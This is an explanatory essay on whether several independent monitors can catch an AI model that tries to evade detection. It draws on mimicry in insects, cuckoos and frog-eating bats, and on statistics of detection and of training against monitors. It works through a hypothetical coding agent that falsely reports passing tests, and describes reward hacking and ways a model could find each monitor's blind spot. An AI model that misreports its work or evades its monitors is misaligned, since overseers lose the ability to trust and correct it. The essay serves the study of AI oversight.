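# Can many independent monitors together catch an AI that tries to evade detection?

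## Monitors, mimics and independent evidence

AI monitoring means checking what an artificial intelligence does for signs of misbehaviour, either while it works or soon afterwards. Most monitored systems are large language models, programs that learn to continue text. Companies now also run these models as agents, which take a task, issue commands to a computer, read the results, and continue until they have finished. A monitor is any system that scores this work for signs of misbehaviour. It may be a second AI model told to look for cheating, or a formula with a few thousand numbers in it. Developers tend to run several monitors at once. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a stack that starts with readings of the AI model's internal state and ends with human responders.

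Monitoring gets harder if the AI model has learned, or is trying, to look harmless. Monitors that catch ordinary mistakes might all miss carefully disguised bad behavior. There are three answers to whether a combination of monitors can still catch it.

The optimistic view is that layering monitors works because they fail for different reasons, so few fakes will get past all of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, uses the phrase "defense in depth", a military term for several barriers in a row.

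The pessimistic answer is that optimisation defeats layered monitors. The optimisation can come from training, which keeps whatever behaviour scores well, or from an AI model that plans how to avoid an alarm. In both cases the search runs against all the monitors together, so five monitors act as one monitor with a smaller blind spot, and the search ends up in that blind spot. *AI Deception* (2025), a long survey of the field, takes roughly this view. It treats countermeasures as a selection pressure under which AI models develop more covert deception, and it expects fixed defences to fail over a system's lifetime.

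Between these stands the view that layering works only while some monitors stay out of training. It grants the pessimist's mechanism but points out that the mechanism needs feedback. A held-out monitor is one whose verdicts never affect the AI model's training, so training has no way to find out what that monitor misses. (An AI model that can work out for itself what the monitor looks for is another matter.)

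Animals face a version of this problem when they try to detect mimics. Harmless insects pass for wasps, and cuckoo eggs pass for warbler eggs, even though predators and warblers have good reason to tell the difference and more than one sense to do it with.

### What each monitor reads

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program that calculates delivery dates, and to confirm that all forty of its tests pass. After the agent's changes, thirty-nine tests pass, but one about leap years still fails. The agent reports that all forty pass.

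An output monitor reads only the final answer or product, which here is the repaired program and a sentence about forty passes. An honest agent would have written the same sentence, so the monitor has little evidence to judge by unless it reruns the tests. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied AI models that pass their data through the same layers several times. It found that monitors that saw only the final answer did much worse than monitors that read the reasoning. In some examples, the final answer got shorter or lost its explanation as the number of loops grew, which left less to judge.

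A behaviour monitor reads the sequence of actions and detects that the test command returned a failure and that no clean run followed before the report. This is better evidence, but a long session may contain thousands of commands, many of them odd for innocent reasons.

A reasoning monitor reads the chain of thought, the reasoning that an AI model writes before it answers or acts. The agent may have written there that the leap-year test is hard to pass and that reporting a pass would finish the job. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a monitor can use this text only if it has legibility (a person can follow it) and coverage (it contains all the reasoning that the answer required). The text could lack legibility if the model reasons in a form that nobody can read, or lack coverage if the model reasons without writing anything down.

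The same requirement also has a mathematical form. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) centers on the conditional mutual information I(Z;O|X), which measures how much the chain of thought Z reveals about the output O to a reader who has already seen the prompt X. If it is zero, the reasoning is statistically unrelated to the output for any given prompt. The practical measure is uplift, which is the accuracy of a monitor that reads the reasoning minus the accuracy of one that sees only the prompt. If a monitor judges 70% of cases correctly from the prompt alone and 85% with the reasoning, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

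OpenAI expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as AI models improve (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). Better text prediction and some changes of architecture let models reason more without writing. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, can give them more control over what they write. The company calls its measurements of these two abilities imperfect proxies, and its forecast does not prove that reasoning monitors have stopped working. They are still used, often with other monitors. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), a trade-press article, describes a monitor that reads the agents' actions and reasoning together after each session.

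A probe reads neither words nor actions. As an AI model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are activations, and the developer fits the weights w and the constant b to examples labeled "honest" or "dishonest". In the delivery-date case, the score might jump as the agent writes "forty", even though the sentence looks normal. This is a realistic hope, because the interpretability company Goodfire reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task), and its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect it.

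A probe needs something consistent to find. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind imagine an AI model that is just a giant table of stored replies. Some of the replies are lies, but knowing where one lie is in the table doesn't help to find the next. Real AI models are not tables, but the researchers still expect simple, reflex-like deception to use one-off mechanisms with little in common.

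A good score from the probe doesn't by itself show that the probe adds anything to a combination of monitors. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) compares monitors of the visible history, the activations and both together, and asks whether activations help predict anything that a capable reader couldn't predict from the visible history alone. If they don't, the activation monitor is in effect a second behaviour monitor.

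### Measuring one monitor, then two

If a monitor raises an alarm on 80 of 100 sessions with a faked test result and on 20 of 1,000 honest sessions, its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 2%. Both rates are needed to judge a monitor, because one that always raises an alarm has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. Most monitors produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

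AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a monitor's scores separate bad cases from good ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. Suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest sessions score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The fake scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1. AUROC can make a monitor look better than it would be in use. In this example, a developer who tolerates no false alarms must set the threshold above 0.7, which catches only one of the three fakes.

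Separation, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average scores of bad and good cases, measured in standard deviations. If honest sessions average 20 points and fakes 40, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 10, then d′ = (40 − 20)/10 = 2. For bell-shaped scores with equal spread, this corresponds to a high AUROC of about 0.92. But limiting false alarms to 1% requires a threshold of about 43 points, which is above the average fake's score, so the monitor catches only about 37% of fakes. With a d′ of 1, it would catch about 9% at the same false-alarm rate.

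So single monitors can be weak where it matters, and the case for layering depends on what a second one adds. If a behaviour monitor and a probe each miss 20 fakes in 100, the number that get past both depends entirely on whether they miss the same ones.

| Of 100 faked results | Independent errors | Largely shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors catch it | 64 | 75 |
| Only one catches it | 32 | 10 |
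| Neither catches it | 4 | 15 |

The "independent" column shows conditional independence. Once it is known that a case is a fake, one monitor's miss says nothing about the other's, and the chances multiply:

P(both miss | fake) = P(first misses | fake) × P(second misses | fake) = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Independence here is conditional on whether a session is honest or fake. Two decent monitors will often agree across all sessions because both respond to that same fact, and this agreement is not a problem. The relevant test is whether their errors coincide among the fakes, and separately among the honest sessions. Using more monitors can also raise the false-alarm rate on honest sessions. If each monitor has a false-alarm rate of 2%, their false alarms are independent, and either alarm is enough to stop the agent, the pair's false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.98², or nearly 4%.

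Conditional independence also depends on which fakes the agent produces. An agent that faked results at random would get past both monitors 4 times in 100. If training then kept the fakes that passed and discarded the rest, the next hundred would look like those four, and the monitors would fail together even though neither had changed. Most of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about whether this can happen, and how fast.

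### Mimics, copied species and receivers

Camouflage keeps an observer from noticing an animal, as when a moth matches the bark it sits on. Mimicry makes an observer who has noticed the animal mistake it for something else. Stick insects are a borderline case, since a bird may see the "twig" and have no interest in twigs. One bad command among thousands of routine ones is camouflaged, while the report of forty passes is a mimic, because the monitor reads it and misclassifies it.

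*Factors affecting the evolution of mimicry* (Wheelwright, 2020) defines Batesian mimicry as an undefended species resembling a defended one. It is named after Henry Walter Bates, who studied Amazonian butterflies and published his explanation in 1862. The mimic benefits when a third party, the receiver, mistakes it for the defended species. Some harmless moths, for example, put off bats by making the sounds of toxic moths. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* analyses this as a game between players with unequal information, in which the receiver has to act without knowing which species it faces. Avoiding every moth that makes the toxic moths' sound works for the bat as long as most of them are toxic, so Batesian mimics do best when they are rare.

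Brood parasites are birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests. The common cuckoo does this to reed warblers, among others, and its eggs often resemble the host's. The warbler is both the copied species and the receiver, because it has to judge imitations of its own eggs. If it misses a cuckoo's egg, it usually loses its brood, because the cuckoo chick throws the other eggs out, but if it rejects eggs too readily, it throws out its own in a false alarm.

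In the AI case, the mimic is a misbehaving model that looks harmless, the receiver is the monitor, and the copied species is honest AI work. Brood parasitism seems the closer match in one respect, because the monitor, like the host, has plenty of genuine examples to compare with. But the AI case is worse than either biological case in another respect, because the agent that faked the test result has written many true test reports and hardly needs to learn the imitation.

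*Mimicry in motion and morphology* notes that, under current theory, a mimic only has to resemble its model closely enough to fool the receiver. Receivers with several sources of evidence should often be harder to fool, but mimics can match more than one source. *Southeast Asian clearwing moths buzz like their model bees* describes a moth that looks only roughly like a stingless bee but flies along very similar paths and makes a closely matching sound. In flight, when the details of its body can't be seen, it is nearly indistinguishable from the bee. The moth is most accurate in the cues an observer could use while it flies, though a match measured with a researcher's instruments is weaker evidence than seeing the moth fool a bird.

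AI researchers have borrowed from this literature. *AI Deception* bases its definition on signalling theory from studies of animals. Deception occurs when a signaller's signal leads a receiver to form a belief that differs from the signaller's own, and the receiver acts sensibly on that belief in a way that benefits, or could benefit, the signaller. The definition does not require intention. In the running example, the developer believes the forty passes and accepts the program, and the agent collects its reward. The survey also counts altering tests to pass a coding evaluation as deception. The philosophical article *Deception as Mimicry* goes further, arguing that deception in general is a case of mimicry and does not always involve a signal.

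Defining deception by its effect is open to a good objection. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it. This looks like deceit, but nothing in the program selects the denial for its effect on anyone. *AI Deception* partly answers the objection by requiring elsewhere that the pattern recur and become more likely the more beneficial it is, a test that coin flips fail. The dispute hardly matters for an output or behaviour monitor, because the test result is false either way. It matters a good deal for a probe, because fakes that come from a plan may share no trace in the activations with fakes that come from a reflex or an accident.

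### Cues and signals

Receivers use two sorts of evidence, signals and cues. *The Evolutionary Importance of Cues in Protective Mimicry* distinguishes them by what shaped the trait. A signal evolved mainly through its effect on the receiver's decisions, while a cue evolved mainly for other reasons but still carries information. Biologists have disagreed over the terms, and one tradition separates them by whether the information has an "intended" recipient, a distinction the paper finds of little use in evolutionary biology.

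A noxious beetle in southern Africa has both a signal and a cue. Its white spots on black are a signal, because they spread by keeping predators away. Its gait is a cue, because it results from how the beetle's body works, though predators can recognise it. Young lizards of the species *Heliobolus lugubris* copy both the spots and the gait, and in the lizards both are signals because both exist due to their effect on predators. Body shape is likewise a cue in ants and a signal in the spiders that resemble them. These definitions depend partly on the word "mainly", and the article warns that it is hard to measure in the field how far predators shaped a given trait.

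In *From Cues to Signals*, Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014) start from the theory that many signals began as cues. They simulated predators and prey, and the prey could evolve to look poisonous or poison-free. The predators rapidly evolved responses to the available cues. Appearance then affected survival, so prey could benefit from changing how they looked.

Mimicry can arise without genes. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, simulated a listener that receives messages from both a reliable outside source and another agent, and cannot tell which is which. If enough messages are reliable, the listener benefits from responding to them, and the other agent then benefits from copying them. Mimicry emerged in these simulations, and both evolutionary optimisation and reinforcement learning could benefit from it. The agents shared a goal,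 so the result is not evidence about deceit, but it suggests that almost any kind of optimiser will produce imitation when a receiver responds to the messages being imitated.

The distinction between signals and cues also applies to what AI monitors read. A final answer is a signal from the start, because training rewards answers for their effect on whoever grades them. A chain of thought starts out closer to a cue, because the AI model writes it to help solve the problem. Activations are closer still. But if the developer feeds a monitor's verdict into the reward, whatever that monitor reads starts to become a signal, and a reassuring reading may then have a cause other than the AI model's honesty. The reason to hold some monitors out of training is to keep some cues from becoming signals in this way.

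### Where the comparison fails

Spiders that mimic ants evolved through natural selection. Those that happen to look slightly more like ants leave more young, so the resemblance builds up over many generations without any spider working out what a bird looks for. Training can change an AI model within days, and the resulting model may be able to reason about its monitors.

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from animal research. A stick insect cannot stop looking like a stick. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes, and would play differently against a different opponent. Mimicry theory was developed for cases like the stick insect and probably extends to the opossum, but it explains much less about the poker player. It is often unclear which of the three an AI model resembles. Smith and colleagues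 discuss an AI model for loan applications that learned in training to get past a monitor. They cannot tell from its behaviour whether it had a plan or a habit, though they think a habit is more likely.

AI models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 into sentences and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Moths don't do this, but the developer also had an advantage that bats lack, because it could read the model's unstated belief.

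The developer also has other advantages that predators lack. A developer can rerun a session with one fact changed, to see whether the behaviour depends on who is watching, and can retrain an AI model that fails. But retraining could also teach the model to pass. A predator cannot avoid shaping the next generation of mimics, because it eats the less convincing ones and leaves the rest. Nature therefore has no real equivalent of a held-out monitor, whose verdicts are kept out of training. Evidence from animals bears mostly on monitors whose verdicts do reach training, or on AI models that adapt to their monitors in some other way.

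A biologist can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and can infer what it believes from how it acts. Researchers have no comparable list of goals for AI models, whose apparent beliefs also shift with the wording of a prompt. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Without such labels, researchers have to estimate a monitor's detection rate from role-play, staged tests, or AI models that they have deliberately given a fault instead.

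## The case that more independent monitors make evasion harder

People who defend layered monitoring usually start by admitting that no single monitor is good enough. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) contrast two approaches to AI safety. In the older one, which they call the unitary model, researchers look for one extremely dependable technique. In the newer one, defence in depth, researchers expect every technique to fail sometimes and stack several so that harm requires more than one failure. Dung and Mai think defence in depth is clearly better for catastrophic risks, which demand more reliability than one technique is likely to offer. Even a technique that was perfect in theory would sometimes fail, because people make mistakes when they write safety code and hardware breaks.

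Other industries adopted layered safeguards long ago. Nuclear engineers try to keep a power plant running normally, install surveillance systems to detect when it isn't, and prepare emergency plans in case those systems fail too. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind appeals to this approach, called defence in depth, when it discusses misuse, and that OpenAI lists it as a core principle. Neel Nanda, one of the Google DeepMind researchers who wrote about the difficulty of testing deception detectors, argues that reading an AI model's internals works best as one layer among several.

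### Holes that don't line up

The usual way to picture this is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and each hole is a condition under which that protection fails. An accident normally happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. For example, if the coding agent that falsely reports forty passed tests writes nothing about its motive, the reasoning monitor misses it. But the agent has still run the test command and received a failure, so the behaviour monitor can catch it. The conditions under which the two monitors fail have no obvious connection.

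If this picture is right, a developer should care about which fakes a monitor misses as well as how many. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in different cases from the others. Suppose a behaviour monitor misses 10 fakes in 100, and the developer can add one more monitor. The first candidate misses only 5 in 100, but the behaviour monitor misses the same five, so five still get past both. The second candidate misses 20 in 100, independently of the behaviour monitor, so only two get past both (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). The developer should therefore choose the second candidate, even though it misses more fakes on its own.

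In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) model their approach on the immune system. The body makes many types of immune cell and a wide range of antibodies, each tuned to different threats, and distributes them to meet infections at many points of entry. Some of these defences are inborn and work against common threats, while others adapt, as when B cells mutate their antibody genes and the body selects the variants that bind to the invader. For AI, they propose combining methods that examine behaviour with methods that examine activations. Most research so far has used only one or the other, and the two groups of researchers don't talk to each other much.

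Reis and La Cava also recommend "strategic diversity", which means checking an AI model with a different kind of method from the one that trained it. A developer who trains a model until its answers get good ratings, and then checks it by rating its answers, will probably get a good result whatever the model is like. Reis and La Cava call such pipelines "doomed to success". Their advice resembles the argument for held-out monitors, but it concerns the type of method and not just whether a particular monitor's verdicts are used in training.

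### The arithmetic

Dung and Mai illustrate the benefit of layers with a short calculation. A single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of 0.01. Now take ten safeguards that are each ten times worse, so that each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, and harm requires all ten to fail together, then

P(all ten fail) = 0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

This is once in ten billion. Ten mediocre safeguards turn out to be a hundred million times safer than one good one.

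The result depends heavily on how good the mediocre safeguards are. A safeguard that fails one time in ten catches 90% of bad cases, but a monitor that has to keep its false alarms rare may catch far fewer. If ten independent monitors each catch 20% of fakes, the chance that a given fake gets past all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about one in nine. That is much better than the four in five that get past one monitor, but far worse than the one in ten billion that would get past ten independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten.

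The developer can do better by combining the monitors' scores before deciding whether to raise an alarm. For independent monitors with bell-shaped scores of equal spread, the separations add as squares:

total d′ = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

To see where the squares come from, take three monitors that each have a d′ of 1.5. Put their scores on a scale where honest sessions average 0, fakes average 1.5, and the standard deviation is 1. Now add the three scores for each session. Honest sessions still average 0, while fakes average 4.5, so the gap has tripled. The random variation has grown more slowly, because independent errors partly cancel. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the sum is √3, or about 1.73. The separation of the sum is therefore 4.5/1.73, or about 2.6, which is also what the formula gives. (When some monitors are better than others, the developer has to weight each score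 by that monitor's own d′ to get the full benefit.)

Suppose the developer can tolerate false alarms on 1% of honest sessions. A single monitor then needs a threshold of 2.33, which is above the average fake's score of 1.5, so it catches only about 20% of fakes. If the scores from three monitors are added together, the threshold is 2.33 × 1.73, or about 4.03. The average fake's total is 4.5, so the combination catches about 61%. A fake that scored 1.5 on all three monitors would set off none of them separately, but its total would raise an alarm.

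| Independent monitors, each with d′ = 1.5 | Total d′ | Fakes caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 20% |
| 2 | 2.12 | 42% |
| 3 | 2.60 | 61% |
| 5 | 3.35 | 85% |
| 10 | 4.74 | 99% |

Squaring also means that weak monitors add little. A second monitor with a d′ of 0.5 would raise the total from 1.5 to only 1.58, and the share of fakes caught from about 20% to 23%. Still, the table is the optimists' best argument, because it shows that monitors nobody would trust alone can together catch nearly every fake at the same false-alarm rate.

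### Looking harmless everywhere at once

So far a miss has been a matter of chance. A second argument is that the mimic itself is limited, because it has to pass every check with the same body. Suppose a fly would look more like a wasp if it were bigger, but its wings would then beat too slowly to copy the wasp's buzz. It could fool a bird that only looked or a bird that only listened, but against a bird that did both, every improvement in its looks would make its sound worse. Biologists have tested for trade-offs like this in spiders that imitate ants.

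Where such a conflict exists, several monitors can catch more fakes than the independent ones in the table. If two independent monitors each miss 20 fakes in 100, about 4 get past both. But if the fakes that most easily pass one monitor tend to be the easiest for the other to catch, fewer than 4 get past both, and possibly none do.

In set notation, let H be all the ways of doing the harmful task, and let P₁, P₂ and P₃ be the ways of working that pass each of three monitors. The mimic needs something that belongs to

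H ∩ P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ P₃

As long as the developer leaves the existing thresholds alone, adding a monitor can shrink this set but can't enlarge it. The intersection could be empty even if each P contains most of H. It could also stay the same size, if everything that passes the first monitor also passes the others.

A link between two traits doesn't always work against the mimic. *A Framework to Understand Interspecific Multimodal Signaling Systems* (Billings and Blumstein, 2020) discusses signals that may be linked through an animal's body, so that it can't produce one without the other. When a male túngara frog calls for a mate, for example, its vocal sac inflates as a by-product. A receiver that checked for the sac as well as the call would gain little against an impostor that called in the same way, because the impostor's sac would inflate too. Linked traits help the receiver only if doing harm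 interferes with at least one of the traits that make the mimic look harmless.

An AI model's output, reasoning and activations all come from the same network, so in this sense it has one body too. Whether the harm gets in the way depends on the task.

A behaviour monitor can catch harm only if the harm requires steps that honest work doesn't. An agent can't delete a customer's files without running a command that deletes them. But an agent that does a job badly on purpose may need no unusual commands, and its record can look like that of a less capable agent that tried.

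A reasoning monitor works only if the task is too hard for the AI model to do without writing out its thinking. Leaving out the incriminating steps would then make the model worse at the task. This constraint weakens as models become able to do more without writing out their thinking, which OpenAI expects to happen.

A probe is hard to evade only if deception leaves a consistent trace in the activations and removing the trace would spoil the deception. Reis and La Cava quote the view that it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception. This seems plausible for the agent with the failed test, which has to represent both the real result and the one it reports. But a model writing a crime novel or a guide to fraud prevention also represents deception, so the probe has to detect something more specific than the topic. Reis and La Cava add that activation-based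 methods mostly detect concepts researchers already know about, and may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

The constraints are therefore strongest for planned deception on difficult tasks, where the AI model has a lot to work out and conceal. They are much weaker for habits left over from training, which may give a probe or a reasoning monitor little to detect. This is fairly reassuring for the optimists, since most people worry about elaborate plans, but it doesn't help with the coding agent if its false report is only a habit.

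### How the fringe-lipped bat checks its prey

The fringe-lipped bat, *Trachops cirrhosus*, lives in the American tropics and finds frogs in the dark by following their mating calls. The túngara frog is one of its favourites. The leaf-litter toad, *Rhinella alata*, is about the same size as the túngara frog and lives in some of the same places, but it secretes a potentially lethal poison.

The prey's mating call is the bat's first check, and usually a good one. According to BioAcoustica's *Trachops cirrhosus*, a bat that hears only this call can tell edible prey from poisonous prey, and prey of a suitable size from prey too large to capture. It also generalises from the calls it knows to those of unfamiliar species. Because the first check works so well, researchers had to make it fail to study the later ones.

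In *How not to eat the wrong frog*, Milius describes an experiment in Panama by Rachel Page of the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute and her colleagues. They played túngara frog calls to attract bats, offered the bats various frogs and toads, and filmed the attacks with high-speed video.

One of the animals offered was a cane toad, which is far too big for this bat to carry. The bats flew towards the call but turned aside in mid-air, probably after judging the toad's size by echolocation (sending out sounds and listening to the echoes). The researchers inferred this from the bats' behaviour. The bat specialist Brock Fenton told Milius that early studies of the species had largely ignored the possibility.

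The leaf-litter toad passed the size check. The bats caught it and then dropped it, and both the bats and the toads survived. To test whether chemicals on the skin had caused the rejection, the researchers coated edible frogs in toad toxins. The coated frogs had the right call, size and body, but the bats dropped them too, either at once or soon after capture, according to Live Science's *Bats 'Taste' Prey Before Eating*.

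| Check | What the bat reads | What it rejects | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a distance | The call | A toad making its own call | Any toad paired with a túngara call |
| In flight | Size, probably by echolocation | Cane toads | Small leaf-litter toads |
| After capture | Chemicals on the skin | Leaf-litter toads and frogs coated in toxin | Edible frogs without the toxin |

The bats needed a different kind of evidence, because the call was a real túngara call and more careful listening would not have helped. They also seem to make the safest checks first, listening from a distance before they risk tasting a toad. Tasting is useful only because the bat can still let go. Similarly, a monitor that reads an agent's session after it has ended is useful only if the harm can still be prevented or undone. It can catch a false test report before anyone uses the program, but it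 can't bring back files that the agent destroyed and nobody had copied.

The taste check is also the strongest case for the joint-constraint argument, because it measures something very close to the harm itself. A toad that lost its toxins to pass would no longer be dangerous. Few AI monitors measure anything so close to the harm. The nearest equivalent in the coding example is rerunning the forty tests, since an agent that passes by fixing the leap-year error has done what the developer asked.

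The experiment was an easier test for the bats than an evolved mimic would have been, because the researchers chose animals that matched the frog in one or two respects without trying to match it in the rest. The results show that a second and third check can stop a fake built to pass the first, but not how well the bats would do against a toad that had evolved under pressure from all three.

Extra senses can also replace one that has stopped working. In *Bats perceptually weight prey cues across sensory systems when hunting in noise*, Gomes, Page and colleagues (2016) let fringe-lipped bats hunt robotic frogs with and without a masking noise. In the noise, the bats preferred a robot that gave off cues to several senses, attacked it faster, and echolocated more. They showed no such preference without the noise. Billings and Blumstein call this use of extra signal components the backup hypothesis,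 as opposed to the idea that each component carries a different message. The bats were looking for food, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about detecting mimics. But a developer could want a backup for the same reason, since a probe might still work if an AI model's written reasoning became unreadable.

### What the case depends on

All of this depends on the monitors' errors being independent, or at least not strongly correlated. If Dung and Mai's ten safeguards always failed under the same conditions, the chance of all ten failing would be 0.1, the same as for one. Dung and Mai reviewed seven techniques, mostly ways of training AI models, and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses are shared. They didn't include monitoring in the comparison, but consider it promising for a layered defence because it differs so much from the techniques they reviewed.

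The formula also counts evidence that the receiver might ignore. Galletta, James and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Consistent decisions of a predator facing potentially poisonous prey*, using six wild-caught fringe-lipped bats. They mixed túngara frog calls with leaf-litter toad calls in steps of 5%, from 5% to 95% frog, and played the mixtures from beneath a robotic frog at the edge of a shallow pool. The bats had already learned that they would get a piece of fish for attacking at a pure frog call and fish coated in ascorbic acid for attacking at a pure toad call. They got nothing for attacking at the mixtures, so each attack showed how the bat interpreted the sound.

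In three of the six versions of the experiment, the robot also inflated its vocal sac and made ripples in the water, both of which the bats can perceive by echolocation. The ripples should have been strong evidence of a frog, because leaf-litter toads don't call from water. The researchers also varied the background between silence, the sound of another bat chewing, and a chorus of frogs and toads.

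Over 1,705 trials, none of these additions measurably changed the bats' main decision. Bats attacked half the time once the mixture reached an average of 63% to 70% frog, depending on the version, and the differences between versions were small enough to be chance. The clearest effect of the extra information was to make some bats take more risks. No bat attacked a mixture that was less than 40% frog when it heard the call alone, but some attacked at 25% when the vocal sac, the ripples and the chorus were all added.

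The robot moved its vocal sac in the same way whatever call it played, so bats that went by the call were ignoring a misleading cue. The experiment also recorded only whether a bat attacked, not what it could learn by tasting. Even so, the bats had a second source of information about their prey and mostly ignored it. Similarly, a developer who installs a probe but lets a reassuring chain of thought settle every case has only the protection of a single monitor.

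False alarms also have to be tolerable. In the control trials of the same experiment, the bats failed to attack at a pure frog call 87 times and attacked at a pure toad call only three times. Some of the 87 were probably bats that had eaten enough, but the caution makes sense because a bat that passes up a frog only misses a meal, while eating the wrong toad could kill it. A developer may not be able to tolerate as many false alarms. If ten independent monitors can each stop the agent and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, together they will stop nearly 10% of honest sessions. The immune system has the same problem, and the body deals with it by destroying T cells that bind too strongly to its own tissues before they can attack it. Reis and La Cava want AI monitoring to include a similar way to suppress detectors that react to harmless behaviour.

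Finally, the target has to stay the same. A d′ of 1.5 measures how well a monitor separated honest work from one particular set of fakes, and the square-root formula holds only for similar fakes. Page's toads could not respond to the bats' checks during the experiment, but many animals adjust to whoever is watching. Billings and Blumstein describe California ground squirrels, which wave their tails at snakes to deter them. When the snake is a rattlesnake, which can sense infrared, the squirrel also gives off infrared radiation, which makes the rattlesnake more likely to turn defensive. The squirrel doesn't do this for gopher snakes, which can't sense infrared. An AI model that could work out which monitors were reading it might adjust to them just as selectively. The immune system copes with changing germs only because it keeps changing its own detectors.

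## The case that an adapting mimic finds what every monitor misses

The calculations behind layered monitoring hold only while the fakes stay the same. Pessimists expect the fakes to change, because training, or the AI model itself, will shift toward whatever gets past the monitors. Their argument has three premises.

First, selection acts on the combined verdict. A bird that listens as well as looks will eat a harmless fly with perfect stripes and the wrong buzz, just as it will eat a fly that gets both wrong. Similarly, if a developer rewards the coding agent only when no monitor raises an alarm, the only information training gets from each attempt is whether it passed every monitor.

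The second premise is that some harmful behaviour passes every monitor, so the set H ∩ P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ P₃ from the joint-constraint argument isn't empty. The third is that enough search, with feedback, will find such behaviour.

If all three premises are true, adding monitors only delays evasion. The first premise is hard to dispute when the monitors' verdicts affect training. The other two are less certain.

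### A thousand tries

Suppose that a random variant of the faked test report passes each of three independent monitors one time in ten. It passes all three one time in a thousand (0.1³ = 0.001), which looks safe. But if the agent produces a thousand different variants, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

With three thousand variants it is 95%. A training run can easily include that many attempts.

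Without feedback, the agent keeps getting through about once in every thousand attempts. The other 999 set off alarms, so a developer who looked into even a few of them would learn that the agent fakes results. Feedback makes the occasional pass dangerous because training reinforces whatever passed. The variant that got through once in a thousand attempts can then become the agent's normal behaviour, which no longer sets off alarms.

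Each added monitor multiplies the search by ten. With ten monitors, the agent would need ten billion tries on average, so random guessing is unlikely to succeed. This is the optimists' calculation, and to answer it pessimists need to show that the agent can search more efficiently than by guessing, which depends largely on what the feedback contains. If the feedback shows which monitors an attempt passed, and the agent can change what one monitor reads without affecting the others, it can learn to evade them one at a time, as a thief would open a combination lock that clicked at each correct digit.

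| Independent monitors | Share of variants that pass all | Average tries with one combined verdict | Average tries with a separate verdict from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 50 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion | 100 |

Suspicion scores help the search in a similar way. If training receives a score of 0.8 for one attempt and 0.7 for the next, it can favour the second even though both raised an alarm. An AI model that can reason about its monitors may need even fewer attempts, because it can discard bad ideas without trying them.

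The example also assumes that the monitors err independently. If the same tenth of variants passed all three, ten tries would give a 65% chance of success, so the chance of evasion depends heavily on how correlated real monitors' errors are. At the other extreme, if passing one monitor made it impossible to pass another, even a billion tries would fail. More searching cannot make the second premise true, because it is a claim about the task and the monitors.

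Now suppose the developer uses two of the three monitors in training and holds out the third. Training takes about a hundred tries to find a variant that passes the first two, then reinforces it, but does not select for passing the third. If the monitors' errors are independent, the held-out monitor still catches nine in ten of the fakes that training produces.

### Holes that many techniques share

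Dung and Mai's review of seven safety techniques bears indirectly on whether something usually passes every check. They used the published literature, without running experiments of their own, to assess which of seven conditions might make each technique fail. The review leaves out monitoring, so it can show what kind of weakness several safeguards might share, but it can't provide a number for monitors.

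Three of the techniques are fairly easy to add to the way companies now train AI models. Human feedback rewards answers that people rate highly. AI feedback replaces the raters with an AI model that applies written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable AI model, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor. The other four techniques are harder to add. In debate, two AI models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the activations linked to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI models, then trains a model on the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

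| Condition | Techniques prone to fail |
|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; debate unclear |
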